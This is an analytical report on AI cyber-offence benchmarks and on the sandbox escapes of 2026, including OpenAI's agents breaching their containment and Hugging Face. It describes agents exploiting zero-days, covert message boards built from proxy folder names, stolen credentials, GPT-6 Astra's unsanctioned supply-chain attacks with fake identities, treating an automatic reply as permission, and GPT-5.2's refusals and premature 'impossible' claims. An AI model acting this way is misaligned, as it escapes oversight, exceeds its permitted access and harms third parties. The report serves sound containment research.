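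In November, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). This was 16.4 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber's score, a gain that OpenAI described as a 51% relative improvement, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, scored 42.4%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, so the general model already had most of the gain.

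Perhaps no model can reach 100%. The designers have no working exploit for most of the flaws, and some may be impossible to exploit.

### Anthropic's Firefox trial

The Firefox trial began with 22 vulnerabilities that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, found in the browser in two weeks, according to *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic then asked the model to exploit them, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this work into a standard test for later models.

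*Firefox 147*, a page in an online digest of Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card, describes a test in which the model gets five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. The model works on Firefox's JavaScript engine in a container that imitates the process in which the browser runs web pages. Anthropic removed the outer process sandbox and some other defences. To succeed fully, the model has to copy a secret file, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. According to *Section 3*, another page of the digest, a controlled crash earns half a point and full code execution earns one.

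| Model | Partial or full success | Full code execution | Full code execution without the two easiest flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | About 0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | About 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 4.4% |

The 72.4% corresponds to 181 working exploits in 250 attempts. But Huang, who writes the newsletter *Agentic AI*, notes that Mythos Preview settled on the same two vulnerabilities in nearly every attempt, whichever crash it started from. Without those two, its rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

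Both numbers matter for containment. An agent that has found many flaws in its sandbox needs only one it can exploit, and Mythos Preview was very good at recognising which to use. If the sandbox's developers have already removed the flaws that are easiest to exploit, the 4.4% figure better reflects the agent's situation.

Letting the model choose the flaw made a similar difference in a trial on the Linux kernel. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to select the most promising, with permission to combine flaws. It chose 40 and wrote working privilege-escalation exploits for more than half of them. In ExploitGym, which assigned the flaw and allowed two hours, the same model solved only 6% of the kernel tasks. The trial by Carlini and colleagues is probably closer to the situation of an agent in a sandbox with old, unpatched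 software. The model may have learned about these public flaws in training, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

An agent that escapes its sandbox may still have to cross an organisation's internal network. AISI built a practice network called The Last Ones to test whether agents can do this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, in which the agent explores the network, exploits flaws, steals credentials and moves from machine to machine. The agent had standard security tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

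AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish the task. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit.

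A month later, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. But the newer checkpoint probably was better, because it also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that network before, and the earlier version had got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial equipment.

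Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, responded to the April result by calculating that a human expert would do the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. This is a sensible objection to the idea that criminals will replace their hackers with AI. But an escaping agent doesn't pay for its own tokens, so cost would restrain it only if the laboratory capped its budget or noticed the spending.

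The lack of active defenders on the network is a bigger limitation. AISI also gave Mythos Preview access to the network from the start and didn't penalize it for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Targets with their protections on

These tests arguably make exploitation easier than it would be in reality. ExploitGym supplied the flaw and its main scores came with protections turned off, the Firefox trial removed the outer sandbox, and AISI gave the model access to the network. A model could do well in all three and still fail against an ordinary browser or a well-maintained server.

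Wang and colleagues tested part of this objection by repeating the tasks each model had solved, this time with standard protections on. The table shows the number of successes before and after for the three models that still solved any tasks.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
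| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

The protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and over 80% of GPT-5.5's. In one V8 task, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line input that crashed only a developers' test build and eventually gained full control of the normal version, but it failed when the researchers restored the protections. The main scores therefore exaggerate what models can do to a protected target, as the sceptic says. Even so, Mythos Preview produced 45 exploits with the protections on, three times as many as Opus 4.6 produced with them all off. The agents also sometimes got around address randomisation through guesswork or side channels, without a second software flaw, which suggests that it is a weaker barrier than Carlini and colleagues assume.

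Later models seem better at getting past protections. ExploitBench, which tests exploits for V8, keeps the heap sandbox on and gives the agent less information about the flaw. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on the version without historical flaws. The tasks in that version dated from June to August 2026, according to Penligent, a security vendor that reprinted OpenAI's results. On Irregular's challenges built from real systems, Astra solved 86 of 226, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's 948 kernel exploits also worked with the usual protections on.

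Carlini and colleagues make the boldest claim about exploiting whole browsers. They say that Mythos Preview wrote one browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's, and that all the exploits they discuss for previously unknown flaws worked on fully hardened systems. They also describe a web page that could write directly to the operating system's kernel when someone visited it. For that attack, the model found the first flaws and wrote the initial exploit on its own, and the researchers then worked with it to add a sandbox escape and a privilege-escalation exploit. Anthropic published only hashes of the browser exploits, so outsiders couldn't check them in April.

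A less dramatic browser result from OpenAI has better outside confirmation. The company reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in V8 that together allowed an escape from the heap sandbox. Google fixed the reported vulnerability and gave it a CVE number. An attacker would still have needed to get past Chrome's outer sandbox.

Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. At least against this model, a laboratory may therefore be safer if its agents can reach a machine only over the network than if they can run programs on it.

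Mythos Preview failed to get past the virtual machine in April, but virtual machines may be a weaker barrier to later models. Help Net Security reports that in controlled tests, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on GPT-6 Cyber, chained several flaws together to break out of virtual environments and run code on the host. OpenAI used the findings to patch software and tighten network restrictions. It also reported problems to outside vendors, so at least some of the flaws were probably in products that other organisations use. The report doesn't name the products or give a success rate, so it is evidence that such escapes are possible but a poor guide to how often a model would succeed.

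## Staged tests of escape from a sandbox

To measure how often models can escape a sandbox, researchers need to run many attempts against a barrier with a known weakness. In March 2026, Marchand and colleagues from the University of Oxford and AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a public set of such tests. They soon revised their paper because newer models did much better.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

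The model gets a command line in a container and has to read a file on the host, which is the surrounding virtual machine and has no known flaws. The file contains a hidden string, and an attempt succeeds only if the model submits that exact string.

Each of the 18 tasks has its own planted weakness. Four are in orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight are in the runtime, the software that starts a container and sets its permissions, and six are in the host's kernel. The tests don't cover hardware side channels, hypervisor flaws or attempts to persuade staff.

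A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a professional who knows about container escapes and can look things up online. A level 1 task would take less than ten minutes, and a level 5 task one to two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and their ratings were always within two levels of the first expert's.

The researchers tell the model that it is helping an ethical security company, that it is inside a container and that its goal is to get out. They don't tell it which weakness to use. In most tasks the model has administrator rights inside the container. It can reach the host and the internet over the network, but it has no search tool. In the first round, each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

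### The first results

GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both succeeded every time at levels 1 and 2 and 40% of the time at level 3. Marchand and colleagues report no successes at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18%.

The paper gives several figures for Opus 4.5, including 52% in the full results, which include two successes at level 5, and 56% in the revision. Errors interrupted 13 of the model's 90 attempts, and different ways of counting those may explain some of the disagreement. The 56% is probably a different measure, the share of tasks solved at least once. Opus 4.5 solved ten of the 18 tasks at least once, and the revision compares the 56% with the same measure for Mythos Preview.

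The 40% success rate at level 3 is an average of very uneven results across tasks. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in nearly every attempt at three of the seven tasks and never at the other four. If a model had an independent 40% chance on every attempt, it would solve a task at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time, so it would be expected to solve six or seven of the seven. Five failures on a task are too few to rule out a real chance of success, but the pattern suggests that repeated attempts by one model are far from independent. Both models also solved the same three tasks, even though they come from rival companies.

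### Bad settings and old code

The kind of weakness matters more for containment than the difficulty level. In eight of the tasks, the operator has misconfigured the container, giving it too many rights or too much access. The other ten use coding flaws from CVE catalogue entries dated 2016 to 2024. Averaging the published results over each group gives GPT-5 a success rate of 98% on the misconfigurations and 10% on the coding flaws. All of its successes on the coding flaws came from a single kernel flaw.

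Even weak models could exploit an exposed control channel for the container manager. Twelve of the 13 models in the full results escaped that way in all five attempts. A real test host had the same weakness in 2024, when OpenAI was giving its model o1 a capture-the-flag exercise. According to Marchand and colleagues, o1 scanned the network, found the open channel, and used it to start containers and read protected files. The host was misconfigured by accident, and OpenAI had not asked o1 to escape. The case suggests that a model may use whatever its test environment exposes to finish its task, but it is weak evidence of hacking skill, because exploiting an open control channel is one of the easiest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench.

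During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models also found four ways out that the researchers hadn't planned. Two relied on the virtual-machine software's publicly known login details. The other two exploited a kernel flaw other than the planted one. In one of these, Opus 4.5 recognised that the old kernel was also vulnerable to Dirty COW and used that instead. But it failed all five attempts at the task that the researchers had built around Dirty COW.

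Marchand and colleagues closed these routes, but AISI takes them as a sign that gaps appear easily in containers, even when security-conscious people design them. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. The same month it described how its engineers had used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. Other laboratories would be wise to do the same before running an agent, since models exploit such mistakes reliably.

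### Larger budgets, hints and refusals

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only about $1 each, so an attacker, or an agent with access to a laboratory's computing budget, could afford to make a great many.

Marchand and colleagues caution that this smooth relationship is an average over very different tasks. On some tasks, all the successful attempts used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that success requires a minimum amount of work. Cutting such an attempt short and starting again would waste tokens. On other tasks, the successful attempts varied widely in length, so many short attempts may work better than one long one. A test with a small budget can therefore miss an ability, since a model that never escapes with 100,000 tokens may still escape with ten million.

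To separate finding a weakness from exploiting it, the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 and named the planted weakness in the prompt. Both models did much better with budgets under 100,000 tokens, so the main obstacle early in an attempt was finding the weakness. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 learns useful things about its environment by exploring without guidance, and that a hint may narrow its search too early. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 could usually identify the weakness by then and failed because it couldn't write a working exploit.

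The newer GPT-5.2 scored 27%, well below GPT-5. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, though they can't check this without knowing how OpenAI trained it. Their analysis of the transcripts found a lot of unwillingness, so I expect that this accounts for much of the drop.

GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks in its first reply, used refusal language in about 46% of its attempts, and stopped using its tools early in 92% of its failures. It often declared a task impossible after 20 to 30 commands. It succeeded on misconfigurations 60% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5, though a newer model is unlikely to have lost such basic knowledge.

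A low score in a staged escape test can mean either that the model can't escape or that it won't try. Only an inability to escape would reassure an operator whose model had started trying to get out.

### Mythos Preview and the revised results

For the revision, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once and escaped in 84% of its attempts. The table averages the published success rates over the two kinds of weakness.

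| Model | Tokens per attempt | Misconfigurations (8 tasks) | Coding flaws (10 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 90% | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 98% | 74% |

The best models had almost no room to improve on misconfigurations, so nearly all the improvement was on coding flaws. Some of that improvement must come from the larger budget. Opus 4.6 is the fairer comparison because it had the same budget as Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview still succeeded about twice as often on coding flaws.

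Marchand and colleagues emphasise how quickly this happened. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview the following April, whereas scores on Cybench took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%. The comparison overstates how quickly models improved on the newer benchmark, because the best models already solved about half of its tasks in the first round and the later models had far more tokens.

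The human difficulty ratings predicted the later results less well. Mythos Preview succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts at level 5 but only 3 of 10 at level 4, and no other model solved a level 4 task. Level 4 has only two tasks, both involving orchestration software, so they may be unusual. Still, a task that would take a person longer isn't always harder for a model.

All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures came after its sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model had crashed it early in the attempt. Crashes also accounted for 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 failures and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. On the harder tasks, success rates stopped rising as the token budget grew. Crashes caused much of this plateau, so the researchers can't tell whether the models had reached the limit of their ability.

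A crash counts as a failure in these tests because, in a real deployment, it would end the attempt and attract attention. That seems right for a single agent if staff treat the crash as a possible attack. But containers also crash without being attacked, and an operator who automatically restarts them would give the agent another attempt.

### Known flaws and no alarms

The researchers built a way out into every sandbox in these tests. All the weaknesses were publicly known, and AISI confirms that every successful breakout in the first round used a previously disclosed one. A well-configured host with current patches should have none of them. Marchand and colleagues chose known flaws because a fixed set lets them compare models, whereas the supply of zero-days keeps changing. AISI also keeps a private set of tests for its own use.

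The tests also had no intrusion detection or monitoring to interrupt the models, so the models could scan the network and try one exploit after another without having to hide their activity. The tests may understate the danger in other ways. The researchers used a simple agent program and think that models might do better with web search, lasting memory or better planning tools.

AISI has since tested models on a target without a planted route, though the target was a company network, not a sandbox. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research domain in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the agents a goal but no method, and they formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of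 15.4 hours and $168 per run.

This is stronger evidence of original work than a SandboxEscapeBench score, but the network had no security staff, though its machines had automatic protection. AISI had also switched off some of Windows' defences, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. AISI had intended the agents to break into the outer machines before reaching protected internal services, but the testers had again left an opening by accident, this time a misconfigured router that let the agents skip that step.

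Most of the evidence on whether AI systems can find unknown flaws in sandboxes comes from AI developers. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host when the browser opened a file.

### An escape on request

SandboxEscapeBench stops once the model has read a file on the host, so it doesn't test whether the model can reach the outside world. In a staged test that went further, Anthropic told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from its sandbox, and the model did so and emailed a researcher.

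The email shows that the model could communicate with someone outside after crossing the boundary. But the model was following an instruction, so the test doesn't show whether it would do this unprompted. A single case also can't give a success rate. The result is compatible with that of the outside testers, who saw the model find no new exploit in their fully patched sandbox, because Anthropic's sandbox may have been easier to escape.

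### Attacks that nobody requested

A model that can escape is less of a worry if it never tries to without being told. AISI tested whether a model would try in September 2026, after several incidents in which agents attacked real systems during security tests. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI gave the model an ordinary cyber evaluation and watched whether it attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Other language models simulated the whole environment, including the internet, so none of the attacks touched a real system. AISI turned off the classifiers, automatic filters meant to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

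In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-5.5 never completed one in these tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. When security reviewers correctly objected, it used fake accounts to argue against them.

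AISI then repeated the test with stricter instructions that limited the scope to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear instructions can't explain all of its behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An operator could partly fix this by making the default reply a refusal. Gooding criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings about these attacks out of its launch announcement, although the company included them in Astra's system card.

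The 29.2% measures the model's behaviour more than its hacking ability. Because a language model decided how the simulated systems responded, a completed attack might have failed against real software. AISI considers the main limitation of the results to be that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Agents can learn a lot about where they are running. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform, had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite measures to prevent this.

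If Astra thought the targets were fictional, it may have been more willing to attack them than real ones, but it may have held back if it suspected a test of its behaviour. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same attacks outside a simulation. AISI also based its scenarios on earlier incidents, so they are best at detecting known kinds of misbehaviour.

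## Reports of real escapes in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. They were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent attacks a practice target through an assigned flaw.

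Three groups have published detailed accounts. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the agents' activity from April to 20 July. Hugging Face described the attack on its servers in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a longer timeline. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices to study the agents' messages and reasoning, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

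### The one service the agents could reach

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container. The agents sometimes had to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog. When an agent requests a package, the proxy downloads it from a public registry or provides a stored copy, so the agent itself never connects to the internet. OpenAI hosted its own installation of Artifactory, which many agents shared using the same login credential. In some training and test runs, agents could also read web pages through a second relay, called WebCache.

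OpenAI (2026) says that ExploitGym gave the models no direct internet access. But the package proxy did have internet access, so an agent that could make it fetch something other than a package could reach the internet through it. By Lampson's transitivity rule, OpenAI needed to be able to trust the proxy or confine it too.

### May: a failed attack, then internet access

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files in Google Drive. The agent couldn't reach them without internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. After a long search for a solution, the agent attacked Artifactory using server-side request forgery, which means tricking a server into sending a request that the attacker can't send directly. The attack failed, but in the process the agent saved a file on the proxy.

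Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database file that its task required. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on the proxy asking for it. On 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the proxy became a message board. The shared credential allowed the agents to write files, so they did this without exploiting a vulnerability, but it still defeated the isolation between their containers.

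On 26 May, the agents succeeded in using request forgery to gain indirect internet access, partly thanks to information they had exchanged on the message board. OpenAI calls the weakness a vulnerability but doesn't say whether JFrog already knew about it, so it could have been a zero-day or an n-day.

On the same day, agents in an unrelated run used WebCache, which they had permission to use, to find six Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally exposed. They used the tokens to create a Hugging Face repository, and then to set up a small relay there that forwarded their requests to other sites. This relied on a permitted function and exposed credentials, not a software flaw. OpenAI has no evidence that this incident was connected to the July attack.

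An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access at about this time, but both continued. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, next lists 11 June, when OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model. The model had access to the same proxy and to the notes that earlier agents had left there.

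### June and early July: control of the proxy, and a partial fix

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a zero-day flaw in an old part of Artifactory that renews login tokens. The proxy failed to check a token properly and gave the agents administrator rights. They also needed the shared credential to exploit the flaw. They created administrator accounts and installed plugins, and by 29 June they were running their own commands on the proxy.

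On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan for open services on OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call team nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept control for another week, until their own traffic overloaded the proxy late on 4 July. While dealing with the outage, responders found the unauthorised accounts and plugins. OpenAI took the proxy offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt one running early the next morning. The company removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable part of Artifactory, limited the kinds of requests agents could make and reported the flaw to JFrog.

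The fix seemed to work at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests the next day. The first agents in Wijk and colleagues' records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents reached a public bug-tracking site about three hours later, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

The rebuild erased the agents' notes but not what the new model had learned. OpenAI says the model had been in training while the message board and the internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that the model had probed its surroundings increasingly often as training went on. Tasks sometimes rewarded results that an agent had reached by going out of bounds, which would have taught the model to do so again. An undetected escape during training may therefore do more damage than one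 during a test, because training can reinforce the behavior.

### The second route out

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the new ExploitGym runs. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on the persistent internal model, which OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

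Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. According to OpenAI's report, ExploitGym has 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved. These make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that couldn't solve its task and had a large token budget had little to do except look for another way to pass.

On 8 July the agents built a new message board out of folder names on the proxy. This again used a permitted function, which required only the minimal rights for installing packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

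The next day, an agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine that held its container. A second agent independently did the same. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of weakness they used. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, but it got around them by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

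In this sequence, the container failed. The network rules blocked a direct connection, but the proxy that those rules had to allow also failed. OpenAI describes no attack on the hypervisor, the layer that the NCSC treats as the bare minimum, and the agents did not need one once the proxy would carry their traffic.

Agents also gained access to systems outside OpenAI to work from. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had put online. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had published an access point that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in, and that the agents hadn't broken Modal's own isolation (quoted in Willison, 2026). The same day, agents searching a public archive of pasted text found a leaked credential for an account at a storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They used the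 account to store stolen credentials and attack files.

One agent used another zero-day to make the proxy store an altered container image under a trusted name. The agent did this so that its own practice target would load the image, which would have let the agent run commands there. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no sign that any system ran the image.

### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

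Agents had guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tests. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on the site, checked that they worked and posted them to the message board.

Early on 11 July, the agents uploaded a dataset that, when processed, made one of Hugging Face's servers expose its configuration, including credentials for the company's internal systems. That afternoon they began running commands on the servers by exploiting a template injection flaw, which lets a user's text run as code. Hugging Face says it has since closed the paths the agents used to run code. The company evidently didn't know about these flaws, so they fit the definition of zero-days, although neither company calls them that.

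After that the agents relied mostly on credentials, taking keys from each machine they controlled and using them to enter the next. In under 13 hours they went from running code in a single server process to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By the end they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to a private repository and triggered its automatic tests, but the change never became part of any product.

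Agents joined the attack quickly. Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of these soon took part. The total was about 700. Hugging Face's longer timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, lists roughly 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of the work happened on a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

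The harm to customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. This fits the conclusion of both investigations that the agents left the sandbox to pass a test. OpenAI thinks they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

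Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The attack ran over a weekend, and one of the improvements the company lists will page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

### Detection at OpenAI, 19 and 20 July

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attackers had accessed any of OpenAI's data.

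Meanwhile, agents were still attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 13 July they had used another zero-day to run code on the rebuilt proxy and steal the secret key it used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents noticed that the Linux kernel on the underlying machine had a recently published flaw (an n-day). They downloaded a public exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine from inside the proxy's container. Marchand and colleagues had planted flaws of the same general kind in SandboxEscapeBench, but nobody had planted this one.

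Willison adds that the agents exploited service accounts that had more rights than they needed. The agents became administrators of the whole cluster and read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the tool that monitored OpenAI's network for intruders. In OpenAI's table of events, this theft comes more than an hour before the kernel exploit, so the unpatched kernel can't have been the only way in.

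A separate group of agents, running on a different internal model, regained control of the proxy on the same day without finding any new flaw. Earlier agents had left the stolen signing key, and code for using it, in a part of the proxy that anyone could read without logging in. The later agents picked these up and so kept the earlier agents' progress, which is the danger suggested by the arithmetic of repeated attempts.

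Monitoring protects a laboratory only once staff act on its alerts, which in this case took over five and a half hours. The alert that finally exposed the agents' activity came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The agents made some of their deepest advances between those times, and took control of the underlying machine at 15:59.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's proxy and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably its own agents and disclosed this publicly the next day.

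### The crossings by route

The table sorts the main steps by what the agents used. A step counts as needing a new flaw if it depended on a weakness the software's maintainers didn't know about.

| Date | Boundary | Route | New flaw needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 8 July | Isolation between agents | Permitted function | No |
| 26 May | Internet block, through the package proxy | Request-forgery flaw | Unclear |
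| 26 May | Other people's Hugging Face accounts | Permitted web access, exposed credentials | No |
| 26 June | Administrator control of the proxy | Zero-day, with the shared credential | Yes |
| 8–9 July | Internet block, through the rebuilt proxy | Zero-day | Yes |
| 9 July | Container, into the surrounding virtual machine | Not published | Unclear |
| 9 July | The proxy's stored container images | Zero-day | Yes |
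| 9 July | Practice application on Modal | Misconfiguration | No |
| 9–10 July | Accounts at Organization 1 and Hugging Face | Exposed credentials | No |
| 11 July | Hugging Face's data-processing servers | Flaws in dataset processing | Yes |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's internal clusters | Stolen credentials, excessive rights | No |
| 13 July | Administrator control of the rebuilt proxy | Zero-day | Yes |
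| 19 July | Proxy's container, into the host machine | N-day in the Linux kernel | No |
| 19 July | Administrator control of the proxy, separate run | Key left by earlier agents | No |

Five of the 14 steps needed a newly found flaw, seven didn't, and two are unclear. These totals depend on how the incident is divided into steps, so the ratio matters less than where the new flaws were. Four of the five were in the package proxy. In July, the agents needed a new flaw to get out of OpenAI's network and another to get into Hugging Face's. Once inside, they moved around mostly with keys and excessive permissions.

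Smaller breaches of containment during training followed the same pattern. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site, although the site had no way to set one. The agent explored the machine, found that its browser had been misconfigured to run with administrator rights, and used them to change the time. Another agent had to recreate a software library from its behaviour alone. It found a flaw in the test's set-up that gave it access to the hidden original, which it copied. The flaw was new in that OpenAI hadn't noticed it, but a mistake in a one-off training task is far easier to find than a zero-day in a commercial product.

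In the AISI test, agents reached GitHub through permitted internet access, without exploiting a flaw. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards in incidents. An operator who wants to prevent agents from communicating should therefore treat every shared place where they can write, even a list of folder names, as a communication channel.

### How far outsiders could check the story

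The most important claim here, that the agents found unknown flaws in the proxy, has support from outside OpenAI. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that the flaws were real and previously unknown, and JFrog fixed them. ToolsLib (2026) reports that the fixed version of Artifactory came with eight entries in the public CVE catalogue credited to OpenAI's findings. It-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* reports that when the entries appeared in late July, neither company had confirmed whether the agents had used these particular flaws. OpenAI's later report gives a catalogue number for the flaw in the handling of container images.

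Hugging Face reconstructed the attack on its servers from its own evidence and from logs on the agents' outside base. Hugging Face's account matches OpenAI's on the main events.

The independent investigation was narrow, as the investigators themselves make clear. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they reviewed dates from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the escapes in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of its safeguards and response. OpenAI's own account is therefore the only source for the failed attack of 8 May, the first internet access on 26 May and the kernel exploit of 19 July.

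Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that the company supplied. To test how complete these were, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. Because most of the transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents or made them look more capable and better coordinated than they were.

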